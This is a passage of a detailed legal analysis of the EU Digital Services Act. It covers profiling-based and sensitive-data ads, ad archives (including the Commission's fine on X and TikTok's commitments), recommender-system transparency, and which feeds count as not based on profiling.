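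The textual argument for the broad reading is good, but under that reading a platform that feeds whole viewing histories into its ad model would be in breach nearly all the time, because almost everyone's history contains something about health, religion or politics. Lawmakers declined to ban profiling-based ads in general, so they may not have intended this. A platform could remove sensitive pages and videos before it builds an ad profile, but it would first have to decide what is sensitive. An order for insulin clearly is, while a video about back pain or a purchase of sugar-free biscuits is harder to classify. The Court does not appear to have ruled on how broadly Article 26(3) applies.

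LinkedIn used to let advertisers target members by the groups they had joined. In 2024 several civil society organisations complained to the Commission that this allowed indirect targeting by special categories of data. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and in June LinkedIn withdrew the option. A complaint can therefore change a platform's ad tools within months, but this case does not settle what the ban covers. The Commission took no decision, and even the narrow reading might cover targeting by a group whose name reveals its members' religion.

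### Lookalike audiences

The law is less clear about lookalike audiences, where a platform looks for people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Suppose an online pharmacy uploads the email addresses of 5,000 customers who bought diabetes medicines, all of whom agreed to this. The platform compares their behaviour with that of its other users and shows the pharmacy's ad to the 100,000 who resemble them most. One of these users, Marta, was never a customer, and the platform holds no record of her health.

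The ban in Article 26(3) may apply even if the platform used only ordinary data about Marta, such as the videos she watches, because the article does not specify whose special category data the profiling has to use. Article 28(2), the ban that protects minors, refers to "personal data of the recipient of the service". Article 26(3) omits those words, which suggests that using the customers' health data may be enough. The resemblance score is also, in effect, a guess at whether Marta has diabetes, unless the software has mainly picked up something else the customers share, such as their age.

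A list of people who bought running shoes would not normally reveal anything sensitive. But platforms may not know what a list contains, especially if the advertiser gives it a neutral name. They could require advertisers to declare that a list reveals nothing sensitive, although a platform that relied on a false declaration would still have used sensitive data.

### When nobody chose the target group

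An advertiser can leave the targeting to the platform. Suppose a clinic that treats depression asks for its ad to reach "adults in Austria". People who watch videos about insomnia and antidepressants click on the ad more often, so the delivery system soon shows it mostly to them, even though the clinic has not selected anyone by their health.

Article 26(3) prohibits platforms from presenting such ads, whoever chose the audience, so the clinic's innocence does not help the platform. If the viewing data reveals information about health, the platform has used that information for profiling. The platform would have a weak defence if it argued that its model processes only numbered videos and has no category for depression, because the Court considered the company's aim irrelevant in the Meta judgment.

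Outsiders would struggle to detect the breach. The public archive must list the main parameters if an advertiser intended to reach a particular group, so the clinic's entry might contain only "Austria, 18 and over". Under Recital 95, archives should also cover delivery criteria, but the list in Article 39(2) does not clearly require them. Marta has a better chance of finding out. Article 26(1) entitles her to the main parameters used to determine who sees the ad, including those the platform chose itself, so a truthful explanation would have to mention the videos.

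### A child with a false age

The ban in Article 28(2) applies only if the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and parents cannot waive it. The DSA does not define "minor", but Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the term means anyone under 18, as it generally does in the member states.

If a 13-year-old opens an account with a birth date that makes her 19, and the platform has no other indication of her age, it does not break the law by profiling her for ads. Article 28(3) does not require platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor, since checking every user's age could mean collecting more data about all of them.

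Suppose the platform's safety software has already estimated that Lena is probably between 13 and 15, and has stopped strangers from messaging her. The platform would have trouble arguing that it is unaware of her age when it sells ads. Article 28(3) does not require the platform to gather more data, but it also does not allow the platform to ignore what it already knows.

The DSA sets no percentage for "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 accounts a 70% chance of belonging to a minor, about 700 of them do. A platform that considers 70% too uncertain will profile those 700 children for ads. If it stops profiling all 1,000 accounts, it loses some revenue from the 300 adults, who see less personalised ads. Profiling the children is so much the worse mistake that a cautious platform should not wait for near-certainty, but the DSA's wording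 does not clearly oblige it to act at 70%.

As with sensitive data, the ban does not cover interests that users declare themselves. If a 12-year-old writes on her page that she likes horses, Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the platform can probably still show her ads about horses. It is not allowed to use her behaviour to predict which of those ads she will click.

### The archive X built

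Individual users cannot see which ads a platform shows to other people, so Article 39 requires very large platforms to publish an archive. For each ad, the archive must list the content, the person or company on whose behalf it was shown, who paid for it, when it ran, any targeting parameters and the number of people reached. Entries must stay available until a year after the ad last appeared. Platforms must give the public a reliable tool for searching the archive by several criteria and a programming interface (API) for retrieving the data automatically.

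If a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the archive includes the reason for the removal but not the ad's content, the advertiser or who paid for it. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticise this rule because it prevents researchers from comparing the disinformation a platform removed with what it left up.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Of that, €35 million was for X's ad archive, and the rest was for its paid blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. The reasoning became public in late January, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The Commission published it later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

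The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes an ad archive that was hard to use. Users had to enter one advertiser, one country and a time period for every search. They could not search by product, topic or target group, so a researcher looking for scams had to know the scammers' accounts already. The results came as a separate file to download.

Each report also took 200 seconds, even if it was empty. The user's browser checked for the result every two seconds, and the tool delivered it only after exactly 100 checks. When Commission staff sent the checks faster, they got reports in 15 seconds. At 200 seconds each, requesting reports one after another on 200 advertisers in all 27 member states would have taken 300 hours. X denied that it had slowed the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture.

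Many ads were missing from the archive altogether. A researcher at a Paris institute had collected 31,362 ads that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. In a random sample of 250, only 58% were in the archive. The researcher also checked 12,175 ads from 20 large advertisers. The archive contained none of one advertiser's ads and 52% of the remaining 11,045. X objected that the study was small and covered only France. The share may well differ elsewhere, but the sampling error for 250 ads is only about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain why 42% were missing.

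For the ads it did list, the archive gave only a link to the original post, which the advertiser could delete. The API returned an error message, even after the Commission's testers subscribed for $100 a month. X said the cause was a bug it had fixed in July 2024, but the API failed again when the Commission tested it in February 2025. X also pointed out that its independent auditors had approved the archive. The Commission replied that an audit does not bind it and that the same auditors had been unable to access the API.

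### X's defence and its challenge in court

X's best argument is that three search criteria are enough, and that users do not need one for every item the archive must contain. Article 39(1) requires a tool that allows "multicriteria queries", while Article 39(2) lists the archive's required contents, and X reads these as separate duties. The Commission answered that information nobody can search for is not available "through a searchable tool", and that the archive exists so that people can discover unknown risks. The Commission's reading suits that purpose better, but the text does not specify which criteria a platform must offer, and the Commission had issued no guidelines. In the final decision, it conceded that the tool need not search influencers' declared commercial posts.

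X also withheld some payers' names to protect their privacy. This reason is less convincing because Article 26 already requires the platform to show those names to everyone who sees the ad.

On 16 February 2026 the X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk each brought an action at the EU's General Court (heise online, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). The official notice of the parent company's case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight grounds. In one, the company argues that the Commission read extra duties into Article 39. If the judges agree about the search fields, they could reduce the fine. That would not excuse the missing ads or the broken API, since the article expressly requires a year's retention and API access.

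Meanwhile, X had to propose a plan to repair the archive. In June, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national Digital Services Coordinators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission nevertheless accepted it on 16 July, after clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and a working API.

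X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. An outside auditor's report is due within six months after that, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Social media*, so researchers may have to wait until mid-2027 for independent confirmation that the archive works. That would be almost four years after the duty began to apply to X.

### TikTok's commitments

TikTok avoided a fine over similar complaints. In preliminary findings of 15 May 2025, the Commission objected that the public could not search TikTok's archive comprehensively (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*). TikTok then offered changes, which the Commission made binding on the day it fined X.

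TikTok must show each ad in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, with the web addresses it links to, and must update the archive within 24 hours. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act* also lists new search filters, the advertisers' targeting criteria, and totals for the users reached by gender, age group and member state. For an ad like the depression clinic's, these totals could reveal that TikTok showed it mostly to young women although the advertiser had asked for all adults, but not that TikTok had picked people with health problems.

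The deadlines run up to 12 months (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*), so the last should expire around the end of 2026. The commitments last five years, according to MLex's *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official Journal* (2026). By accepting them, the Commission gave up a formal finding that TikTok had broken the law. In return, it obtained detailed promises without a lawsuit over the meaning of Article 39, and it can fine TikTok for breaking them.

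### Whether Article 38 covers ads

If the system that selects ads counts as a recommender system, very large platforms must also offer an option for ads that doesn't use profiling, and Marta could turn off the profiling without relying on the GDPR.

Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the DSA's rules on recommender systems also cover ads. The DSA defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information, and Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as "information designed to promote the message" of a person or company. Neither definition makes an exception for paid content.

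The structure of the law points the other way. Article 34, on systemic risks, lists recommender systems and "systems for selecting and presenting advertisements" as separate items, which suggests that the legislators saw them as different things. The specific rules they wrote for ads also don't mention an opt-out. A right to refuse all profiling-based ads on the largest platforms would have been a major concession to the members of Parliament who wanted to ban such ads, so one would expect the text to state it explicitly.

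These objections are serious but do not outweigh the definitions. A list can name one kind of system separately because it deserves attention, and an opt-out is a much milder restriction than a ban. The literal reading is therefore stronger, although neither the Court of Justice nor the Commission appears to have confirmed it.

Marta can already withdraw her consent or object to direct marketing under the GDPR, which limits what she would gain. But under Article 38 she would not have to argue about the platform's legal basis, and the Commission could enforce the option directly instead of leaving the matter to the Irish data protection authority. The ads also could not use any profiling. Meta's "less personalised" ads might not qualify, because Meta selects them partly by how a person has responded to earlier ads.

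## What platforms must disclose about their recommender systems

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain how they choose and order what people see, even if no user asks. It covers every recommender system, including those that do not profile users. According to Freshfields, the article does not cover search engines. On that reading, ChatGPT and Google Search must offer a non-profiling option under Article 38 but need not publish main parameters under Article 27.

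The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 had already imposed a similar duty on marketplaces, booking sites and search engines, which must disclose what determines their rankings. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the older rule exists purely for businesses, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. For example, a hotel could already find out what raises its ranking on a booking site, and Article 27 gives its guests a similar right.

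### What the text asks for

Under Article 27(1) of the Digital Services Act, a platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to modify or influence them. Under Article 27(2), the platform must explain why the system suggests certain information, including at least the "most significant" criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Article 27(3) governs how users switch between options where there are several.

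Freshfields concludes that platforms need not list every parameter or reveal how much weight each one has. The DSA's wording supports this, because it requires reasons for the parameters' relative importance but not numerical weights. But a platform can hardly explain why watch time matters more than likes without disclosing that it does. Platforms must therefore at least describe the rough order of importance in words and give reasons for it.

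A platform's reasons for favouring some ranking criteria over others may be awkward to state. Around 2011, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour watch time (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that people liked a video. Another is that longer viewing lets YouTube show more ads. Both may be true, and Article 27 does not specify whether a platform that gives the flattering reason must also give the commercial one. A user who reads only the flattering reason would be misled about whose interests the ranking serves.

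"Importance" is also ambiguous. In the invented video ranker from the first section, finishing a video had a weight of 1, sharing it 5 and hiding it −20. The platform could truthfully call any of these reactions the most important one. Hiding has the largest weight. The chance of finishing contributes most to video A's score, at 0.6 points, because people finish videos far more often than they hide them. Sharing puts video B ahead of video A, because it gives B 0.5 points and A only 0.1.

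A short notice could still do the job:

> We rank videos by how likely you are to finish, share or hide them, based on what you did with earlier videos. A likely share counts several times as much as a likely finish, because we want people to discover videos worth passing on. A likely hide has the largest effect and lowers the video's rank, because people hide what they did not want to see.

This notice has no exact weights, but a reader learns what the platform is trying to achieve and which actions change the feed.

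### A system described, not a decision explained

Marta, the user in Vienna whose feed is full of diet videos, would see the same description of the recommender system as every other user. She would learn from it that finishing a video affects her recommendations, but not that she finished eleven diet videos in October. She can learn that only from a copy of her data under the GDPR. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of an individual result, but an ordinary feed ranking does not entitle her to one. She can read the platform's description without proving that the ranking has harmed her.

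A user could in principle work out why she sees so many diet videos by combining the rules in the platform's terms, which the DSA requires, with her own data, which she can request under the GDPR. This works for a ranker that uses three reactions and has published priorities, but not if the platform lists hundreds of signals without saying which count most.

Platforms could give more specific explanations. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), a study of TikTok feeds, gives the example of telling users that they had liked 20 sports videos among the last 50, and presents such messages as a way to comply with the DSA. A message like this would be far more useful to Marta than a general notice, and she could check it against her own memory. But Article 27 requires a description in the terms and conditions, not a message beside each video, so a platform that shows these messages does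 more than the article requires.

The same study estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos in each user's timeline followed the user's known interests. TikTok apparently used many of the others to try out new topics. To explain those videos honestly, TikTok would have to say that it had little reason to expect the user to like them and showed them to find out.

### What Instagram, TikTok and YouTube publish

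In *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) compares what Instagram, TikTok and YouTube disclose about their recommender systems. The chapter is based on a 2025 paper Fabbri wrote with Ludovico Boratto. Fabbri read the platforms' first audit and risk reports, from 2024, and their public explanations, then checked whether the settings in the mobile apps matched what they described. In the table, a signal is a piece of information the system uses, such as whether someone watched a video to the end.

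| | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals named | 442 | 170 | 12 broad groups |
| User controls named | 55 | 22 | One for each group |
| Separate lists for different recommender systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditor's view on Article 27(2) | Complied | Complied | Complied |

Instagram publishes "system cards" for ten recommender systems, including those for the main feed, Stories, comments and search. TikTok's help centre groups the signals TikTok uses into user interactions, information about the content and information about the user. YouTube's audit report mentions watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes and similar items, without specifying which affect the home page and which affect the videos suggested next. Google has said elsewhere that YouTube has more than 80 billion parameters, presumably counting individual data points rather than kinds of information.

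Instagram names the most signals, but a list averaging 44 per system is hard to describe as the *main* parameters. A user who wants to see less of something cannot tell whether to stop liking it, stop watching it or unfollow an account. TikTok's groups are easier to understand, although "user interactions" covers almost everything a person does in the app.

According to Fabbri, neither Instagram nor TikTok explains the relative importance of its signals. Fabbri argues that Instagram would breach Article 27(2) if "relative importance" means the weight of each parameter. Instagram's auditor, EY, found that it complied. EY defined the main parameters as the most important reactions that the system predicts and the most important signals behind each prediction. It then defined the "most significant" criteria in almost the same words, leaving out the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.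 Article 27(2)(b) requires those reasons even if Freshfields is right that platforms may keep the weights to themselves, so the objection to Instagram's cards does not depend on whether platforms must disclose weights.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was satisfied that TikTok complied with Article 27(2) but not with Article 27(1). TikTok had described filters, and settings such as language, as options to influence the main parameters, and KPMG did not count them as such. Filtering out a hashtag, for example, removes videos from the pool but doesn't change how the system uses a person's behaviour to rank the rest.

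The descriptions also had gaps that anyone could verify. Article 27(1) covers "any options", but the relevant Instagram card did not mention that users can choose how much political content they see from accounts they do not follow. Facebook's card for notifications left the main parameters blank until an update in March 2025.

*Navigating the Digital Services Act* (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024) points out that Instagram and TikTok only linked to their explanations from the terms and conditions, which may not satisfy Article 27(1). Read literally, "in their terms and conditions" seems to require the text itself to appear there. For users, the link is probably a smaller problem than an explanation that leaves out reasons, because few people read the terms and a separate page can be clearer.

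### Explanations that do not fit the facts

TikTok also explains why it recommended individual videos. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested these explanations in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* using sockpuppets (accounts run by software). They knew what each account had done, so they could compare the reasons TikTok gave with the account's behaviour and the details of each video.

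TikTok gave one account the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended, although the account had never commented on anything. Many other explanations did not match the accounts' behaviour either. TikTok also always included reasons that were too general to be much use, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

The error appeared in a third of the videos, so it was not a rare glitch. TikTok may have used the sentence as a stock phrase for any sign of interest, or its software may have generated explanations separately from the ranking, but the researchers could not inspect the system to find out. TikTok may also have changed the feature since they published their results in May 2024.

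Because Article 27 does not require explanations for individual videos, false ones do not prove that TikTok's general description is wrong. But they may conflict with the GDPR, because a statement that a particular person commented on certain videos is personal data, which Article 5 requires to be accurate. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, also see a risk for audits, since an auditor who relies on a platform's own explanations may be checking the platform against false information.

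Researchers can test a platform's general description of its recommender system by changing an account's behaviour and watching the feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this on TikTok in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*. In the first of three phases, new accounts each watched more than 200 videos on one topic, such as cooking, fitness or sports betting (Northeastern Global News, 2026). The feed responded to the accounts' behaviour, which supports TikTok's statement that interactions matter.

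The results were less favourable to TikTok's description of its controls. Marking a video "Not interested" was the most effective explicit way to see less of a topic, but TikTok had made the button hard to find. Once the accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. TikTok's help centre correctly lists "not interested" among the options but gives users no reason to expect that the effect may wear off.

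Such experiments can show that a signal TikTok names has an effect, but they can't rule out that an unnamed signal matters more. Gamba and colleagues note that large platforms first select candidates from an enormous stock of content and then rank them, and that outsiders can access neither stage. Results also go out of date as platforms change their software. A platform's description is easiest to test if it makes a definite prediction, for instance that finishing a video affects the feed more than liking it. No experiment could refute a statement such as "We use your interactions to personalise your experience", because it would be true of almost any feed.

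### Spammers and trade secrets

One of the two main reasons platforms have to keep their descriptions vague is that details of a recommender system may help malicious actors exploit it, as Reviglio and Fabbri acknowledge. For example, a seller of fake medicines who learns that shares count heavily can buy fake shares. The Platform-to-Business Regulation exempts information that would, with reasonable certainty, enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results, but Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has no such exception.

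Disclosing some kinds of information, above all the thresholds that spam filters use, could help people manipulate a recommender system. A platform can usually leave these out because they are not among the main reasons it suggests a video. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for general priorities, because spammers can discover these by testing. A spammer can post a hundred videos, pay people to share half of them and see which half does better. Ordinary users do not run experiments like that, so they are the ones mostly kept from knowing the priorities when platforms keep them secret.

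The second reason is competition, since a rival that knew a platform's exact formula could skip years of testing. But the most valuable parts of a recommender system are usually the trained model that makes the predictions and the data behind it, and a list of priorities reveals neither. In 2023, Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code, including weights under which a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, but it did not publish the trained model.

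The DSA also gives authorities access to details that platforms do not have to publish. As Freshfields explains, the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator in the platform's home country can demand an explanation of a system's design, logic and testing, and the Commission can order access to the algorithms themselves. Approved researchers can request non-public data. Trade secrets are a factor in decisions on such requests, but they do not justify omitting the general reasons that Article 27 requires platforms to give the public.

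Some critics want platforms to publish much more. In *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, calls for platforms to disclose all categories of input data and their weights. Platforms could feasibly disclose the weights they give to predicted reactions, since there may be only a few dozen. Disclosing weights for inputs is harder because in a modern model an input such as watch history has no single weight. Its influence depends on all the other data the model has about the person and the video. A platform could instead report how much its predictions worsen when it removes an input, which would be more informative than billions of internal numbers.

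*Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) warned that the transparency rules might remain "a paper tiger", because they prevent neither distortions of competition nor ideological bias. Article 27 does not dictate what a platform prioritises. A marketplace may rank products by its own profit margin, but must disclose this if the margin is one of the main parameters. Customers can then shop elsewhere only if an alternative exists.

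### Questions to platforms, promises from AliExpress and the case against Shein

On 2 October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube and Snapchat for detailed information on the parameters of their recommender systems and the systems' role in spreading certain risks, including harm to mental health. It asked TikTok how the company prevented manipulation and reduced risks to elections and media pluralism. All three had until 15 November to answer. SCL's *European Commission requests for information about recommender systems* (2024) explains that the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and that the replies could lead to formal proceedings.

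The Commission made these requests mainly to examine how the companies assessed and reduced risks, which requires more detail than users get. It was not accusing them of breaking Article 27. But if a platform listed different priorities in its answers than in its public terms, the Commission would have good evidence that the public terms were inadequate.

The Commission went further with AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace. When it opened proceedings in March 2024, it suspected AliExpress of, among other things, failing to disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems. AliExpress offered to change its practices, and on 18 June 2025 the Commission made these commitments binding for five years. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) describes two that concern recommender systems. AliExpress must explain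 in plain language how it recommends products, in its terms and conditions, in its transparency centre and on the search results page. It must also give users, with or without an account, an easy way to choose whether each system personalises its recommendations.

Putting the explanation on the search results page is an improvement because customers can read it while looking at the ranking. An independent Monitoring Trustee reports to the Commission on whether AliExpress keeps its promises, and breaking one is a breach of the DSA. But it is unclear from the published summary how specific the explanation must be. Chapman would prefer a list of input data and weights to general information, and objects that the promise of a "user-friendly option" for personalisation sets no measurable goal. Chapman also notes that AliExpress may have made more detailed promises to the Commission in confidence.

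The €550 million fine that AliExpress received on 20 July 2026 was for a different breach, failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that AliExpress had not properly assessed how its recommender and advertising systems made the problem worse, and that it had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. An explanation under Article 27 would not necessarily have revealed this, because a marketplace can accurately tell customers that it recommends products similar to those they have viewed while recommending counterfeit shoes.

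On 17 February 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over the transparency of its recommender systems. The Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Shein must disclose the main parameters of these systems and offer an easily accessible option without profiling for each one. *Commission opens official DSA investigation into SHEIN* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the Commission set no timetable. It also suggests that the non-profiling option does not follow directly from the DSA, but this overlooks Article 38.

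The Commission announced the case without explaining what it considers wrong with Shein's disclosures. It accepted commitments from AliExpress instead of ruling on that company's original text, so it did not have to decide how much a platform must reveal about the relative importance of its parameters. A decision against Shein under Article 27 could answer that question, unless Shein also settles.

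## What counts as a feed not based on profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling. It uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR and does not describe the option any further. Whether a particular feed qualifies therefore depends on that definition.

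### What the article leaves open

The duty applies to each recommender system separately. Instagram describes ten of them, so a switch that changed only the main feed would leave nine without the option. A platform may provide one switch for all its systems or a separate one for each.

Article 38 does not require the option without profiling to be the default. In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that recommender systems should not use profiling by default, but the legislators did not include this in the DSA. Article 38 therefore allows a platform to give every new user a personalised feed and leave it to them to change it.

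The article does not prescribe any order for the feed, although people often call the option a "chronological feed". A list of bestsellers, a selection by human editors and a random order can all avoid profiling. A chronological feed can still be based on profiling, for example if the platform picks the 200 posts that a user is most likely to enjoy and then sorts them by date.

The option is also allowed to be worse than the personalised feed, because Article 38, unlike the Digital Markets Act, does not require an equivalent alternative. A dull feed can therefore comply. A blank page is more doubtful, because it recommends nothing and so is hard to describe as an option for a recommender system, and under recital 94 users should "enjoy alternative options". A Dutch lawsuit by the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom against Meta and a complaint about YouTube raise the separate questions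 of how easily users must be able to find the option and how long their choice must last.

A video app with 30 million users in the EU does not have to offer a feed not based on profiling, so its users have to rely on the GDPR. If they object to profiling based on legitimate interests, they must give reasons, which Article 38 of the DSA does not require.

### Amazon's challenge

The Commission designated Amazon's marketplace, Amazon Store, as a very large platform on 25 April 2023. Amazon did not dispute that the store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it went to court before it had to offer a non-profiling option. It asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation (case T-367/23), or at least to free it from that duty and the duty to publish an ad archive. Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems* reports that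 in September 2023 the court refused to suspend the non-profiling duty while the case was pending, but suspended the ad archive duty. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that suspension in March 2024.

Amazon argued that without profiling, customers could not easily find the products most likely to interest them. It added that the option did nothing to prevent a "systemic risk", the kind of large-scale harm to society that the strictest DSA duties are meant to reduce. Amazon also argued that profiling helps small businesses, because without it the store would have to promote better-known companies' products. It cited a 2018 Commission policy paper on disinformation as evidence that the option was meant to give people varied sources on social media, an aim that Amazon said had little relevance to shopping.

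The General Court (2025) dismissed the case on 19 November. It reasoned that Article 38 cannot harm customers, because they can keep the personalised recommendations or return to them if they dislike the alternative. This choice strengthens consumer protection, one of the interests that the DSA's systemic risk rules cover. The judges were not convinced that profiling inherently favours small sellers, since large companies can make niche products too. Even if it did, that would not show a breach of Amazon's own freedom to conduct a business. Amazon had also not explained why it could not let customers find niche products by searching with criteria. The 2018 paper did not bind the legislators.

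The court accepted Amazon's argument that Article 38 interferes with its freedom of expression, because the article restricts how Amazon may present products to customers who choose the option without profiling. But it found the interference justified, since Amazon may still offer profiled recommendations and the article does not otherwise limit how it presents products in the version without profiling. This supports the view that a platform can design its non-profiling feed largely as it likes.

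The court's reasoning about customers depends on the option being voluntary, so it would not apply to a law that banned profiled recommendations altogether. The judges also applied a lenient test, asking whether the legislators' choice was manifestly inappropriate, so they did not have to decide whether shoppers benefit from the option. Amazon weakened its case by not estimating what the changes to its computer systems would cost.

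Tar reported on 2 February 2026 that Amazon has appealed (*Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission won but has also appealed (C-47/26 P), arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon attack certain DSA provisions in this case, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, the validity of Article 38 could remain open until a platform challenges a decision enforcing it. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either appeal.

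The General Court described the option as showing people products selected "without any reliance on the collection of their personal data". This wording may cause problems in later cases. Read literally, it is much stricter than Article 38, because a system can use personal data without profiling anyone. A feed of accounts that Marta follows would fail the literal test, since the list of those accounts is personal data about her.

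A literal reading is probably wrong. The sentence answered Amazon's claim about harm to customers, and the judges did not have to decide which systems qualify. A few paragraphs earlier, they had quoted the GDPR's definition of profiling, which Article 38 expressly refers to. They also suggested that customers could find niche products by searching with criteria, and a customer's search terms can be personal data.

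### Six feeds

The difficult word in the GDPR's definition of profiling is "evaluate". A platform does not normally evaluate a user by following her instructions, but it does when it infers what she wants from her behaviour. No court appears to have applied the definition to all the common kinds of feed, so the conclusions below are interpretations of the text.

| Feed | What it uses about the viewer | Is it profiling? |
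|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | The accounts she follows | No |
| Most popular posts in the country | Her country | No |
| Results for a typed query | The words she typed | No, if her history does not affect the results |
| Items similar to the one on screen | The item on screen | Probably not |
| Ranking by the last ten minutes of clicks | Her recent behaviour | Yes |
| Ranking by stated interests | The topics she chose | Probably not, if the system only applies her choices |

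**Newest posts from followed accounts.** Suppose Marta follows 80 accounts and the platform shows their posts newest first. This feed is not based on profiling, because the software only selects posts from the accounts she chose and sorts them by time. It uses personal data, and somebody reading her list of accounts could guess a good deal about her, perhaps including her politics, but the software makes no such guesses. Hiding posts from people she has blocked is not profiling either, nor is leaving out videos she has already watched, provided that the platform uses her history only to avoid repeats. If it also left out posts it expected her to ignore, it would be predicting her behaviour, which is profiling.

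**Most popular posts in the country.** In its draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, the EDPB (2025) gave the similar example of a shop that shows its bestselling products first on its home page. The shop does not need to know anything about the visitor, so the board saw no processing of personal data in the recommendation. For a national list, the platform also has to know which country the visitor is in. The GDPR lists location among the personal aspects that profiling can evaluate, but looking up a country to show everyone there the same list hardly evaluates anyone. The Article 29 Working Party similarly wrote in its 2018 guidelines that sorting people by known characteristics such as age or sex is not necessarily profiling and that the purpose matters.

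The smaller the group, the less certain it is that a list of what is popular within it avoids profiling. A list of what is popular among women aged 25 to 34 in one district of Vienna uses Marta's age, sex and address to predict what she will like. A platform could reply that a national list does the same, because it assumes that Austrians like what other Austrians like. The difference is one of degree, and lawyers could draw the line in different places. It would be sensible to draw it where the platform chooses the group because membership helps predict what a person will enjoy. A platform can have other reasons for grouping people by country, such as language, delivery and which content is legal.

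A search that only compares the typed query with the text of posts or products is not profiling. The query may reveal something sensitive, such as an illness, but looking for matches does not evaluate the person who typed it. If two people search for "jaguar" and one gets cars while the other gets big cats because of what each has read before, the system is profiling them. The same distinction applies to ChatGPT, which profiles users if it chooses web pages with the help of interests inferred from earlier conversations, but not if it only looks for pages that fit the question.

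A platform can recommend items similar to the one on screen. It can measure similarity by content, so that one bread recipe leads to another, or by other people's behaviour. If 300 of the 1,000 people who watched a video about bread also watched one about sharpening knives, the platform may list the knife video under the bread video. This requires processing 1,000 viewing histories, but the platform uses them to learn about the two videos, not about any of the viewers.

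The list under the bread video is not based on profiling Marta, because everyone who opens the video sees the same list, and the system would produce it for a visitor it knew nothing about. Somebody could object that the platform still predicts her interest in knives from her decision to watch the video, but by that reasoning almost every row of related products in an online shop would be profiling. The platform starts profiling once it uses her viewing history, for instance if the list under the third video she watches also depends on the first two.

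**A feed ranked by the last ten minutes of clicks is based on profiling.** Suppose Marta opens the app, finishes three cooking videos and skips two about football, and the platform moves cooking up her feed. The platform has observed her behaviour and predicted her interests from it. The draft guidelines state that "behavioural analysis for prediction purposes constitutes a profiling activity", and nothing in Article 4(4) requires a minimum period or a permanent file. The feed therefore differs from the list of similar items, though a platform might compare the two and call the feed "session-based" because it deletes the record when she closes the app. Deleting the record soon is good for her privacy, but the feed still relies on profiling. This is also true if she uses the app without an account and the platform recognises her device.

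**Ranking by stated interests.** Marta ticks "cycling" and "cooking", and the platform shows her posts with those labels, newest first. This feed is arguably not based on profiling, because she told the platform her interests and it did not evaluate them. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius reason the same way about ads that rely on what a person has declared. The purpose of Article 38 also supports this reading. According to the General Court, the article allows people to choose, to a certain extent, the information they see, and ticking a topic is a very direct way of choosing. A strict lawyer could still argue that any feed sorted by interests is based on profiling, because the GDPR mentions interests as one of the aspects that profiling evaluates.

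This option can easily turn into profiling. If the platform knows that people who tick "cycling" tend to like craft beer and adds beer to Marta's feed, it is predicting a preference she has not stated. The same applies if it ranks the cycling videos by how likely she is to finish each one. And if the platform ticks the boxes from her viewing history and she just leaves them ticked, the interests themselves are the result of profiling.

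### Scores for authors and filters for children

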